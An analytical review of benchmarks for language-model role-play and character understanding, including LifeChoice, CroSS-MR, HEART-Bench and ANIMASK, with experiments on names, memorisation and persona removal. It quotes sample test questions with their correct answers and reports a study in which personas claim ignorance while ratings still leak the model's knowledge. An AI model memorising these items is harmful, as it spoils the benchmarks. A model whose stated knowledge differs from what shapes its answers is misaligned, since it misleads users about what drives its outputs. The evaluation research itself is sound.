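GPT-4 scored 26.08 per cent, about one point above guessing, when it was given passages found by keyword along with the situation, the question and the options. If a model could pick the right answer from the situation, question and options by common sense or good manners, the score should have been higher. Scores were similar on the revised version, at 27.98 per cent for GPT-4o and 28.51 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

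Another experiment supports this. Xu and colleagues divided the text before the decision into five equal parts and gave GPT-4 a profile based on the first part, then the first two, and so on. Accuracy was close to 25 per cent for most of the 40 characters they sampled when the profile covered only the early text, and it rose as the profile covered more of the story.

In both experiments, however, the model was still told to play a character based on a profile, and a profile full of irrelevant passages can mislead it. A model that sees three scenes of a character hiding from danger may choose to hide again, even if it would have chosen differently without a profile. The score without a profile could therefore be higher than 26 per cent. The missing condition would be easy to add by leaving the profile out.

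A model can also score near chance on average while having strong default tendencies. Suppose it always picks the most honourable option. It will be right about Valjean and wrong about Michael Corleone, and over a mixed set of characters it may score near 25 per cent even though its defaults decided every answer. The low average is good evidence that defaults do not raise the overall score much, but it does not show that the model got Valjean right because it understood him.

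### Decisions driven by character and by plot

Xu and colleagues also had a model sort the decisions by motive. Character-driven decisions come from personality, emotions, relationships, values or personal goals. Plot-driven decisions are responses to outside events, such as a conflict, a mystery, a pursuit or a betrayal. A test of character should depend mainly on character-driven decisions.

The description helped much more with character-driven decisions. When personality was the motive, GPT-4 got 62.09 per cent right from a description alone and 35.89 per cent from passages alone. When values were the motive, it got 55.93 and 33.86 per cent. Passages worked slightly better for most plot-driven decisions, including those about intrigue and betrayal, where GPT-4 got 53.86 per cent right from passages and 48.75 per cent from a description. This is the best evidence that LifeChoice measures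 something about character, because the description helps most when the decision depends on what the character is like.

The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. The published shares of the twelve motives add up to about 113 per cent, although each decision is supposed to have only one motive. Personality and values both have a share of 27.12 per cent, so one of them is probably a copying error. If the other shares are correct, about 62 per cent of the decisions are character-driven. The breakdown by motive also does not match the main results. CharMap's overall accuracy in the 2024 version was 67.95 per cent, but only one of the twelve motives reached that level.

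More than a third of LifeChoice's questions therefore seem to depend mainly on following the plot. The character-driven questions also require reading, because the model has to find the relevant history in a long book. A high score is good evidence that a model can use a character's past to predict a decision, but much weaker evidence that it understands the character's personality in a way it could apply in a new situation.

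### Why did Nora leave Charlie?

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) originally developed CroSS-MR, in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, to test whether a model could write a useful profile of a character after reading a novel. A second model read the profile and tried to answer questions about the motives behind the character's decisions. Later studies have used the same questions to rank role-playing models.

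The questions cover one main character from each of 126 novels published in 2022 and 2023. GPT-4 wrote 641 questions from SuperSummary's chapter summaries. Some could be answered from common sense or grammar, so the researchers had GPT-4 write three new wrong options for each question, all likely motives phrased like the right one. Two annotators then kept 445 questions. Their agreement on whether the questions met the rules was very high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.91, but this does not show that they would have picked the same motives.

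One question is about why Nora Stephens, an ambitious literary agent, decides against a long-distance relationship with Charlie at the end of the summer. The options are that she fears long-distance relationships are doomed, that she needs to focus on her growth and independence, that their goals no longer match, or that their frequent arguments are harming her. GPT-4-Turbo chose the first, on the grounds that partners had left Nora before and her family's past had made her protective.

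That explanation uses the profile, but the choice hardly requires it. The question describes a decision about a long-distance relationship, and only the first option mentions such a relationship. A reader who knew nothing about Nora might choose that option for this reason, or because it describes a common worry.

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the profile to measure how much it contributed. The generated profile, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote from the novel, had four parts: attributes (such as background and skills), relationships, events, and personality. The reference profile came from the experts' material.

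| Profile available to GPT-4-Turbo | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reference profile | 63.07% |
| Generated profile, complete | 57.75% |
| Generated profile without attributes | 57.38% |
| Generated profile without relationships | 57.30% |
| Generated profile without personality | 57.08% |
| Generated profile without events | 48.54% |
| Personality only | 42.62% |
| No profile | 40.90% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 15.9 points above chance without a profile and 38.1 points above chance with the reference profile, so about two fifths of its above-chance score didn't depend on the profile. Common sense about why people do things probably accounts for some of this, and the model may have memorized a few of the novels. The wrong options may also have contained clues, since GPT-4 modelled all three on the right answer.

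Removing the personality part lowered accuracy by 0.67 percentage points, or three of the 445 questions, while removing events lowered it by 9.21 points, or about 41 questions. CroSS-MR therefore appears to hardly test personality.

Yuan and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the personality part made little difference. They point out that events contain elements of the other parts, so a model can work out what a character is like from what the character has done. This is reasonable, since someone who learns that Nora has been left several times does not also need to be told that she is wary.

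But the personality part alone also raised accuracy only slightly, from 40.90 to 42.62 per cent, or about eight questions. If the answers depended on personality, a direct description of it should have helped more, though the descriptions may have been too general. The paper's sample profile describes a reporter named Margot as "tenacious, intelligent, and compassionate", which would fit many fictional heroines and would not explain any particular decision.

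Events can also help for a reason unrelated to personality. The profiles cover the whole novel, so the events part may include the decision in the question and the reason for it. The model would then only have to find the sentence. Xu and colleagues make this criticism in the revised LifeChoice paper, describing the task as extracting information from a profile. LifeChoice avoids the problem by ending the text before the decision. A useful experiment for CroSS-MR would keep the earlier events and remove everything from the decision onwards. If accuracy stayed near 57 per cent, the case that events reveal personality would be much stronger.

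Until somebody runs it, CroSS-MR is better evidence of how well a model reads a plot summary than of how well it understands a character. Two human annotators with the reference profile averaged only 72.58 per cent, so either the profile often lacked the necessary information or some motives were open to more than one interpretation.

### Scores in 2026 and how the two rankings compare

Researchers now often use the two tests together. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025), for example, runs both tests with and without written thoughts for the character. The most useful comparison is in *MEMROLE* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on 1,000 LifeChoice questions and all 445 CroSS-MR questions. The paper's own model, MemRole-32B, is a version of Qwen3-32B trained to reason from a character's memories to a decision. The table shows nine of the models.

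| Model | LifeChoice | Rank | CroSS-MR | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 85.14% | 1 | 65.18% | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 81.46% | 2 | 51.05% | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.87% | 4 | 61.27% | 8 |
| MemRole-32B | 79.11% | 6 | 69.83% | 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.02% | 9 | 57.96% | 10 |
| HER-RL | 76.78% | 10 | 45.27% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.69% | 13 | 67.12% | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.68% | 16 | 49.61% | 15 |
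| Qwen3-8B | 69.86% | 17 | 41.36% | 18 |

The best LifeChoice score has risen from 67.95 per cent in 2024 to 85.14 per cent, but not all of the increase comes from better models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 64.89 per cent in the revised LifeChoice paper and 78.02 per cent here, a difference that must come from the choice of questions, the profile or the prompt. On CroSS-MR, the best score is now less than three points below the human average, but GPT-5.4, a general model, scores only about four points higher than GPT-4-Turbo did with the reference profile in 2024.

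If both tests measured the same understanding of characters, they should put the models in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the 19 models, the squared differences add up to 432, so ρ = 1 − 2592/6840, or 0.62, a moderate correlation. Much of it comes from CoSER-8B, Qwen3-8B and CharacterGLM-6B, which all have 8 billion parameters or fewer and take the last three places on both tests. Without them, the correlation among the remaining 16 models falls to 0.37.

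Two models cause most of the disagreement. GLM-5 is 2nd on LifeChoice and 14th on CroSS-MR, while GPT-5.4 is 13th on LifeChoice and 2nd on CroSS-MR. Leaving them out raises the correlation among the other 17 models to 0.83. There is no good reason to exclude them, since the gaps are far too large to be sampling error, but the correlation depends heavily on a few models. Some of the other differences in rank aren't meaningful, because the models in 5th to 9th place on LifeChoice are only 1.3 points apart, about one standard error.

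The results of training also suggest that the tests overlap only in part. MemRole-32B beats the model it was trained from by 7.4 points on LifeChoice and by 20.2 points on CroSS-MR. Training on how memories lead to decisions helped more with explaining decisions than with predicting them, although the reverse might have been expected.

The scores depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two LifeChoice scores differ by 13 points, which is more than the gap between almost any two models' LifeChoice scores in the table. Papers also use different versions of LifeChoice. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) still describes the one with 388 novels. Developers can use the scores to compare models within one paper, but not across papers.

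### Giving several characters the same decision

In both tests, each question is about one character, and GPT-4 generated the wrong options to be plausible. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on character. It uses 11 invented people with different Big Five profiles, each with 1,000 memories written by a language model. All 11 face the same situations, and experts decided how each would respond. The wrong options in a question are other characters' responses.

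Each option is therefore right for some character, so a model that always picks the most sensible response will be right for only one of them. In one question about an injustice in the community, all four options involve filing the same complaint. The target character is very introverted and fairly conscientious, so the right answer is to prepare the case alone and keep it short. In the other options, the character also gathers allies, moralises or assigns blame.

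Unlike LifeChoice, HEART-Bench also tests models given only the character's occupation and an identification code. In this condition, the 16 models scored between 24.5 and 29.1 per cent. With relevant memories, the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, reached 64.9 per cent. On a sample of 150 questions, people scored 80.8 per cent and the same model 64.0. Accuracy fell below chance when models were given another character's memories of the same kind of situation, which confirms that the wrong context can be worse than no context. Unhelpful context may also have lowered accuracy in LifeChoice, where models given keyword passages scored near chance.

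In HEART-Bench, adding the character's full personality profile to the memories raised Gemini-3.8-Flash's score from 64.9 to 77.7 per cent. In CroSS-MR, the personality part of the profile added less than one point when events were available. Some of the HEART-Bench gain is to be expected, because the experts used the same profiles to decide which responses were right. Still, the result shows that a multiple-choice test can be sensitive to personality if its options reflect different personalities.

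The models played some of the 11 characters better than others. With memories available, they averaged 57.9 per cent for the highly conscientious character but only 28.1 per cent for the one with low conscientiousness and 28.3 per cent for the one with low openness, which is hardly better than guessing. The memories of the last two may have been harder to interpret. The models may also have struggled because a careless person and one with little curiosity are very unlike a typical AI assistant.

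## When the model already knows the character

The people in HEART-Bench are invented, so the models in that study could not have learned about them in training. With Hermione or Valjean, the actor model may have already learned the right answer. A model that has learned the Harry Potter novels can play Hermione as studious and her classmate Draco Malfoy as a bully when given only their names. A model without that knowledge would play both as its default polite assistant.

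### One description, three names

Suppose a tester writes a persona for a schoolboy who is brave, loyal and quick to lose his temper. The tester gives it to the same actor model three times, calling the boy Harry Potter, then Daniel Marsh (an invented name), then Sherlock Holmes, and asks the same Big Five questions each time.

If the scores barely change when Harry is renamed Daniel Marsh, the answers come mostly from the description or the model's defaults. If the agent matches readers' ratings of Harry only under his own name, the model was drawing on its memory of him. This comparison can understate the role of memory, because a description that mentions a lightning-shaped scar identifies Harry under any name.

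The Sherlock Holmes version tests whether what the model learned about Holmes in training can override the description in the prompt. If the boy becomes cold and analytical, although nothing in the persona suggests it, the name is influencing the answers. A general drop in quality would be weaker evidence, since the odd pairing of name and persona might be enough to cause it.

The earlier formula put the persona and the model's memory under a single weight, w. Two weights can separate them:

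y = a·p + b·k + (1 − a − b)·m

Here p is the score that the description supports, k is the famous character's score as the model remembers him, and m is still the default. The Harry and Holmes versions have the same description and the same actor model, so p and m cancel out when the tester subtracts one score from the other:

b = (y₁ − y₂) / (k₁ − k₂)

In an invented example, if the agent scores 3.7 for agreeableness as Harry and 3.1 as Holmes, and the remembered characters would score 4 and 2, then b is 0.6/2 = 0.3. A tester could roughly estimate k by giving the model a name and no description. The calculation assumes that a misleading name carries as much weight as a fitting one, which may well be false.

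### Replacing the name with a placeholder

*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* reports a simpler experiment. The researchers replaced the target character's name throughout the prompt with "anonymous character", then restored the name in the model's replies before scoring so that the placeholder could not affect the score.

One of their two benchmarks was CharacterEval, which has 77 characters and 8,032 questions in Chinese. A separately trained scoring model rates each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for character consistency, the average of five measures that cover knowledge, behaviour and manner of speaking.

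| Actor model | With the name | With the placeholder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

Only GPT-4o's fall is statistically significant, and it is about 2 per cent of the scale's four-point range. Half of it comes from the behaviour score, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607. The three knowledge scores fell by only about 0.05 each, although they should have fallen most if the name mainly helped the model recall facts. Across CharacterEval's 12 measures and all three models, 31 of 36 scores were lower without the name, so the effect is probably real. But it is small, and Llama's scores on all three knowledge measures rose slightly.

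On the other benchmark, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of replies for 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. Replies written with the character's name in the prompt won more often. However, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to prefer replies with more knowledge and memories related to the role, "the richer, the better". A judge that follows this instruction will reward remembered details whether or not they are in the persona.

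The researchers replaced only one name, so the experiment measures the effect of removing one clue to the character's identity. The small differences therefore do not show that memory matters little. In their example, the anonymous character still has friends called Ron and Hermione. In a sample reply, the agent playing Malfoy without his name mentions Potter, Longbottom and Gryffindor. It may have found these names in the prompt, but a model that knows the novels could easily work out who it was playing.

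The researchers also added a four-letter personality type to the anonymous prompts. On CharacterEval, this raised GPT-4o's character consistency from 2.801 to 2.975 when the type came from the agent's own questionnaire answers, and to 2.875 when it came from fan votes. Gemini gained at most 0.035, and Llama's score fell slightly. On RoleAgentBench, the researchers made 12 comparisons per model, using both four-letter types and Big Five profiles. On average, Gemini's replies with personality information won 40 per cent of the time and lost 29 per cent. GPT-4o's won 33 per cent and lost 27 per cent, and Llama's won and lost about 21 per cent each.

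Oddly, GPT-4o's own labels helped more than the fans' labels. The agent had inferred its label from the anonymous description, so the label could hardly have added new information about the character. It may have changed the style of the replies instead. With its own label, GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 2.541 to 3.337, more than three times the drop from removing the name, and its score for diversity of expression rose from 2.020 to 2.938. In the sample replies, Malfoy scoffs and crosses his arms in the version with a label, while the anonymous version has no stage directions. If the scoring model favours stage directions, a label could raise the score without making the portrayal more accurate.

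### Where names matter more, and where they do not

Changing every name can have a much larger effect. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) replaced the names in six tests of story understanding with names from another culture, so that Sheldon became Jie Zhang. GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing who was speaking in television dialogue fell from 78.2 to 32.0 per cent. In a check with human readers, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points.

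On PERSONET, a test about the personalities of characters in novels, GPT-4o fell only from 56 to 52 per cent and DeepSeek V3 from 44 to 40, while Llama 3.3 fell from 62 to 46. All the PERSONET scores are even whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 50 questions, so a four-point fall may be only two answers. A smaller effect on novels than on scripts would make sense, though, because a script prints the speaker's name beside every line, whereas a novel seldom states the answer to a personality question so directly.

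Newer models still depend on characters' names. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of whether models notice insincere politeness, changed the names in 508 questions but kept the characters' ranks, relationships and dialogue. Four models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points on average. A fifth, which the researchers had trained for the task, kept its accuracy.

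*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that a character's being well known had almost no effect on role-play itself. It compared 109 well-known characters with 102 invented ones, using the same format for all the profiles. In interviews, none of the five actor models played the known characters more than 0.07 points better on a five-point scale. In acted scenes, the invented characters scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher out of 100, though the difference was significant for only one model.

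Jun and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the Sherlock Holmes one. They swapped the personal attributes of known and invented characters and left the rest of each profile unchanged. Average scores changed by less than 0.2 points in interviews and by about one point at most in acted scenes. The tests could detect a change in the profile, since rewriting moral characters as immoral ones lowered the scene scores by about 20 points.

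The length of the profiles may explain why familiarity made little difference. They averaged 622 words for known characters and 551 for invented ones, and each contained well over a hundred separate facts, which left the model little to add from memory. A character's name should matter more when the persona is short, as Hermione's is in InCharacter, although that agent could also look up her dialogue.

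How the persona is organised may also matter. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) had a model rate from 1 to 10 how similar an agent's replies were with the original and the anonymised persona. In English, Qwen3-8B scored 8.67 with an ordinary summary and 8.97 with a persona that described how the character behaves in different situations, along with instructions for using it. The gain is modest, and similar replies are not necessarily good, because a model that gave the same bland answer for every persona would also score well.

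### What the three tests do about memory

InCharacter hides the character's name only from the interviewer model. The actor model has to be told that it is playing Hermione, so it can use anything it learned about her in training.

To limit the effect of models' prior knowledge in LifeChoice, Xu and colleagues left out books with more than 5,000 reviews on the website Douban and replaced the names of people and places with placeholders during testing. They checked the review threshold by asking GPT-4 questions about books with different numbers of reviews, including thirty published too recently to be in its training data. GPT-4's accuracy was clearly higher for books with more than 5,000 reviews, while its results for less popular books were similar to those for the new ones.

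This is good evidence that memory had little effect on the scores of that version of GPT-4. It does not cover later models, which may have been trained on more text about the same books. The choice of examples is also puzzling, because *Les Misérables*, *The Godfather* and *A Song of Ice and Fire* are all very famous. Either the examples come from outside the final dataset or the filter missed them. Replacing names with placeholders would not disguise Valjean, because a convict who becomes a mayor and lets himself be arrested to save a stranger is recognisable without a name.

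CroSS-MR relies on its novels being recent, which protects the test only until developers train models on newer text. The training data for models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.4, may include these novels from 2022 and 2023, or at least reviews and summaries of them. Researchers could check by running a new model without a profile. If it scored far above GPT-4-Turbo's 40.9 per cent under the same condition, memory would be a likely reason, although better common sense could also raise the score.

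### Knowledge that the persona rules out

A model may also use knowledge that the persona explicitly says the character lacks. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this knowledge leakage and studies it in simulated survey respondents rather than fictional characters. For example, a company might have a model play a thousand consumers, some of whom have never heard of its product. A product rating has no correct answer, so a single rating cannot reveal a leak. Asking the persona what it knows is not conclusive either, because the same model writes that answer.

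The researchers therefore paired obscure real items with invented twins that had similar names. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a food supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They generated 1,158 possible twins and discarded 697 because at least one of the tested models claimed to recognise them. The final set had 178 pairs in six areas, including supplements, household chemicals and brands. The known facts about the real item were favourable in 88 pairs and unfavourable in 90. Five models rated the items from 1 to 7, producing 145,560 ratings in all.

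In the main condition, the prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item. When the researchers asked two of the models about 24 of the real items with this prompt, the personas never claimed to know one in 96 answers from each model. Yet the five models rated favourable real items 0.324 points higher than their twins on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.243 to 0.407). The difference was positive for every model, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins. This leak of the model's knowledge into the ratings is small compared with the effect in expert personas, who were free to use that knowledge and rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones.

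For unfavourable items, the average difference was only 0.077, and its confidence interval included zero, but this average combines opposite results. Real household chemicals and food additives, for which the question was directly about a documented hazard, scored 0.359 points below their twins. Real brands and civic organisations, for which the questions were less direct, scored 0.438 points above theirs.

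Lee and colleagues suggest that two influences are at work. A real item may seem familiar, which raises its rating whatever the facts are, and the facts themselves may push the rating up or down. If d₊ is the real item's lead over its twin for favourable items and d₋ is its lead for unfavourable ones, the two parts are

F = (d₊ + d₋)/2 and S = (d₊ − d₋)/2

F is the part of the lead common to both kinds of item, and S is the part that depends on whether the facts are good or bad. For household chemicals, d₊ was 0.285 and d₋ was −0.565, which gives F = −0.140 and S = 0.425. For brands, d₊ was 0.505 and d₋ was 0.631, which gives F = 0.568 and S = −0.063. The models seem to have used what they knew about the chemicals but preferred real brands simply because they were real. This interpretation assumes that good and bad facts have equally strong effects. The researchers grouped the areas only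 after seeing that the average was near zero, so the pattern needs a new test.

The twins may not be a fair comparison, because someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still guess from the word "husk" that it is a plant fibre, while "humb" gives no such clue. The invented names also carried hints, since models without any persona rated twins of favourable items 0.791 points higher than twins of unfavourable ones. The study has no ratings from people who really did not know the items, so it cannot separate knowledge from guesses based on the name. It does show that a persona's denial of knowing an item is poor evidence that the model is ignoring what it knows.

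### When memory belongs in the performance

Some of what a model already knows belongs to the character it plays. *When role playing do models believe what they say* describes a model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882, denies knowing about DNA and readily asserts that species change through natural selection. Darwin knew about natural selection, so the model should use that knowledge even if the persona description omits it, but he could not have known what DNA does. The leakage study is a reason to check more than whether the model denies knowing about DNA. A tester could ask the model, as Darwin, to judge a real twentieth-century theory of inheritance and an invented one that sounds equally plausible, and see whether it consistently prefers the real one.

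How much an actor model should remember about a fictional character also depends on the point in the story. In LifeChoice, Valjean should remember his years in prison, so a model that recalls them from the novel is doing what the role requires. But Valjean does not yet know that he will confess, and a model that remembers the confession can answer without working out what he would do. Researchers can cut the text just before the decision, but that does not remove the later events from the model's memory.

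Wang, You and colleagues tested this limit with questions about things the character could not know, such as later events in the plot. With an ordinary persona in English, Qwen3-8B scored 8.85 out of 10 for not giving away the answer, but 6.63 for responding suitably, for instance by admitting uncertainty instead of confidently making something up.

Jiang and Ferraro argue that models should use memory selectively when they interpret stories. In one experiment, they told the models to identify the speaker of a line from relationships, events and personality, rather than by recalling who had said it. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent with the original names, far less than when the researchers replaced them. The instruction evidently changed how the models answered, but they may still have recognised many of the lines.

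A developer may also want a famous character to differ from the original, for example a Harry Potter who grew up in a happy family and trusts adults. The model's knowledge of Harry's friends and school would still be useful, but its knowledge of his childhood would contradict the persona. A good test would include questions about the changed parts of his life, because an agent that relied only on the novels would get them wrong.

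## What the model does when the persona is removed

Changing a character's name limits what the actor model can recall, but the model keeps its default tendencies, which can match the answer key by coincidence.

A tester who concludes from a high score that an agent follows its persona is relying on four premises:

1. The agent's answers agree with the answer key.
2. The answer key describes the character correctly.
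3. The agent would have answered differently without the persona.
4. The agent behaves in a scene the way it answers in the test.

The score shows only that the answers agree with the key. The key's accuracy depends on the fans, experts or models that wrote it, and testers need a separate measurement to learn whether the answers carry over to scenes. To test whether the persona made a difference, they give the actor model the same question or situation without the persona and check whether the answer changes.

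A test of whether a model can follow a persona should require its results to differ when the persona is removed. A model that already resembles a character can match it without using the persona, just as a patient actor can play a patient man without pretending. Such a match does not show that the model can follow a persona it does not already resemble. For instance, GPT-4-Turbo scored 40.9 per cent on CroSS-MR without a profile, and that score is no evidence that it can use one.

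### Replaying a story's decisions

Zhang and colleagues designed ANIMASK to find out what the persona contributes to each decision a character makes. They used 20 English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts. They kept only stories that none of the six actor models showed signs of remembering, so knowledge of the characters from training is unlikely to explain the results.

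A language model reads each story up to a freeze point, roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the way through, and writes a persona for every main character, covering traits, values, manner of speaking, relationships, private knowledge and goals. One actor model then plays all the main characters from the freeze point onwards. Another model determines who acts next and what the consequences are, without a predetermined plot. Each of the six actor models replayed all 40 stories, for a total of 240 replays.

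A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, listed 3,846 decisions from the replays that had something at stake, such as granting a request or abandoning a plan. For each one, the researchers rebuilt the prompt the character had received at that moment and replaced the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story." The character kept its name, its location, its memories of events and the history of the replay, but lost its traits, relationships and goals. The same actor model then chose a new action.

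The judge sorted both actions by how hard the character pushes, using five labels.

| Label | What the character does |
|---|---|
| Yield | gives way, drops a plan or complies under pressure |
| Hold | waits, watches or puts off acting |
| Press | pursues a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating |
| Oppose | openly refuses, accuses or stands firm |
| Cross | uses force, threats, coercion, theft or deception, or breaks a rule |

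The judge also read the persona and the situation without seeing the action, and named the label that the persona called for. It could add one neighbouring label if the persona clearly supported it. These one or two labels form the implied set I. If y is the label of the action taken with the persona and y₀ is the label without it, then

adherence = share of decisions where y is in I

efficacy = share of decisions where y is in I and y₀ ≠ y

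Adherence measures how often the character acts as its persona requires. Efficacy counts only those decisions that follow the persona and whose label changes when the persona is removed.

### Caspar refuses to leave Nell

In one story, the restorers Caspar Wick and Nell Sorrel have finished a job in Lady Isolde Varne's manor and want to be paid and leave. Isolde orders her servant to keep the front door shut and put them in separate rooms. In his persona, Caspar values solidarity with a companion in danger, so the judge decides that the persona calls for "oppose" and supports no other label. With the persona, GPT-5.5 has Caspar refuse to be separated from Nell, which the judge labels "oppose". Without the persona, Caspar walks towards the foyer as directed while looking for exits, which the judge labels "press".

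The decision counts towards both adherence and efficacy. The table shows where it falls, with invented outcomes in the other three cells.

| | Action fits the persona | Action does not fit the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Same label without the persona | Caspar refuses in both versions. He follows the persona, but it makes no measured difference. | Caspar walks to the foyer in both versions. The default overrides the persona. |
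| Different label without the persona | Caspar refuses with the persona and walks to the foyer without it. The persona is effective. (actual result) | Caspar attacks the servant with the persona and walks to the foyer without it. He follows neither the persona nor the default. |

The label "press" is debatable, because walking to the foyer as ordered sounds like compliance. Under its instructions, the judge should label complying under pressure as "yield", and should check for this before considering "press". This decision stays in the same cell under either label, since neither is "oppose", but an equally doubtful label could move another decision to a different cell.

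### Most decisions fit the persona anyway

The main results cover 2,824 decisions by characters who passed an interview testing whether they still knew their traits and relationships.

| Actor model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default fits the persona | Persona prevails when the default does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 74% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 73% | 59% |
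| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.83 | 0.07 | 81% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 | 0.18 | 74% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 72% | 54% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.84 | 0.16 | 74% | 60% |

GPT-5.5 acted within its personas 86 per cent of the time, but 69 of those 86 percentage points came from cases where the label was the same without the persona. A tester who saw only the adherence score would credit the persona with all 86 points.

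The efficacy scores understate how well the models follow their personas, though. If the default already fits the persona in 74 per cent of decisions, even a model that follows the persona perfectly can change the label in only about 26 per cent. GPT-5.5's efficacy of 0.17 is about two thirds of that maximum. The last column of the table is a fairer measure because it leaves out decisions that the model would have got right anyway. By that measure, five of the six models usually followed the persona, although Kimi's 54 per cent has a confidence interval of 47 to 61. Gemini's default fitted the persona most often, but when it did not, Gemini usually kept to its default.

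The model may give the same correct answer with and without the persona, yet still be following the persona when it has one. A driver who would have stopped at a junction anyway may still be obeying the police officer who tells her to stop. Removing the officer would not show whether she was obeying, but having the officer wave her through would. Similarly, a tester could change Caspar's persona so that he cares only about his own safety, and see whether he leaves Nell behind.

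The five labels also hide some of the persona's influence. More than half of the decisions called for "press", which covers asking, bargaining, cooperating and confessing, so a character who begs for money could get the same label as one who proposes a business deal.

### How much did the persona really change?

When the persona is removed for one decision, its earlier effects remain. When Caspar refuses to leave Nell in round 13, he has already acted on his persona for twelve rounds. The model without the persona reads about all of those rounds and may continue the behaviour it finds there. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat efficacy as a lower bound on the share of decisions that the persona changed, and adherence as an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the true share would be between 17 and 86 per cent.

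Even the lower bound assumes that the action changed because the persona was removed, not by chance. The actor models sample words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different actions. If Caspar would have refused on one run and complied on another, some of the measured efficacy is due to chance. The researchers expect most of this variation to leave the label unchanged, because the labels are broad. A second run with the persona in place would show how often the label changes when the prompt stays the same.

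The judge may also have found more differences between persona and default than people would. When three of the researchers labelled 150 decisions by hand, efficacy was 0.18, compared with 0.25 from the judge's labels. Neither figure applies to the whole study, because the sample was chosen to include many disagreements between persona and default.

To remove the persona's influence on the history as well, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 replay all 40 stories without personas from the start. Like the replays with personas, these left the central conflict less resolved than the original endings did, but the gap was larger. The personas therefore moved the stories slightly closer to the originals, by 0.57 points on the seven-point scale for how far the conflict had been settled.

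*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind. The researchers reran five Claude Code agents for 30 hours in an island world, without their persona file and with a shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. Five agents are too few to rule out a difference, and comparing the range of activities could miss differences in how the agents did them.

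### Are the models too cautious for their characters?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the actor model limits how far a character will go. Without the persona, the action was weaker than the persona called for in about one decision in six, and stronger in about one in ten. The table shows the results for each label the persona called for, across all six models. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

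| Persona calls for | Share of decisions | Default matches | Action matches | Action is weaker | Action is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 59% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 66% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 80% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 70% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 66% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In a fifth of the calls to cross a line, the character's action was weaker than the call. These misses do not by themselves show a limit, because "cross" is the top of the scale and any miss has to be weaker. Characters missed calls to yield more often, and those misses had to be stronger because "yield" is the bottom of the scale.

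Across all decisions, about 7 per cent of actions taken with the persona were weaker than the persona called for, and about 10 per cent were stronger. The persona seems to have corrected much of the model's default caution. It made the largest difference when it called for forceful behaviour, raising the share of matching actions by 15 points for "oppose" and 14 for "cross". These figures are more consistent with a cautious default than with a fixed limit on what a character can do.

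The replayed stories were subdued overall. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and about half ended in a standstill, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses.

The prompt may have contributed to this caution. For every character, it said that "Caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting, or de-escalation are all acceptable" when they suited the character, and that drama should never be added for its own sake. A novelist given the same advice might also leave the secretary undecided. The prompt was the same with and without the persona, so it cannot explain differences between the two conditions, but it could have made both more cautious. Rerunning the stories without that advice would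 show how much of the caution comes from the models.

### Interviews with and without the persona

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed the characters at five points in each replay, using separate copies of the conversation so the interviews could not affect the story. The six models' average trait scores were between 93 and 96 out of 100. When GPT-5.5 played the characters without personas from the start, it still averaged 79, compared with 96 with them.

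One reason is that the model could infer a lot about the character from the story. A character who remembers spending days looking for water for her neighbours is probably persistent and generous, even if nobody lists those traits. The scoring also let bland answers do well, because the judge started from full marks and took points off for contradictions. Caspar got 100 for saying he would get Nell out of danger before saving himself, an answer many models would probably give for any decent character.

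Without personas, the characters' average score was 79 and the median was 90, but a fifth of them scored below 60, compared with about one in a hundred characters with personas. Scores without personas also fell by 13 points between the first and last interviews. So the persona mattered most for characters that the model could not easily guess, and it kept the portrayal stable.

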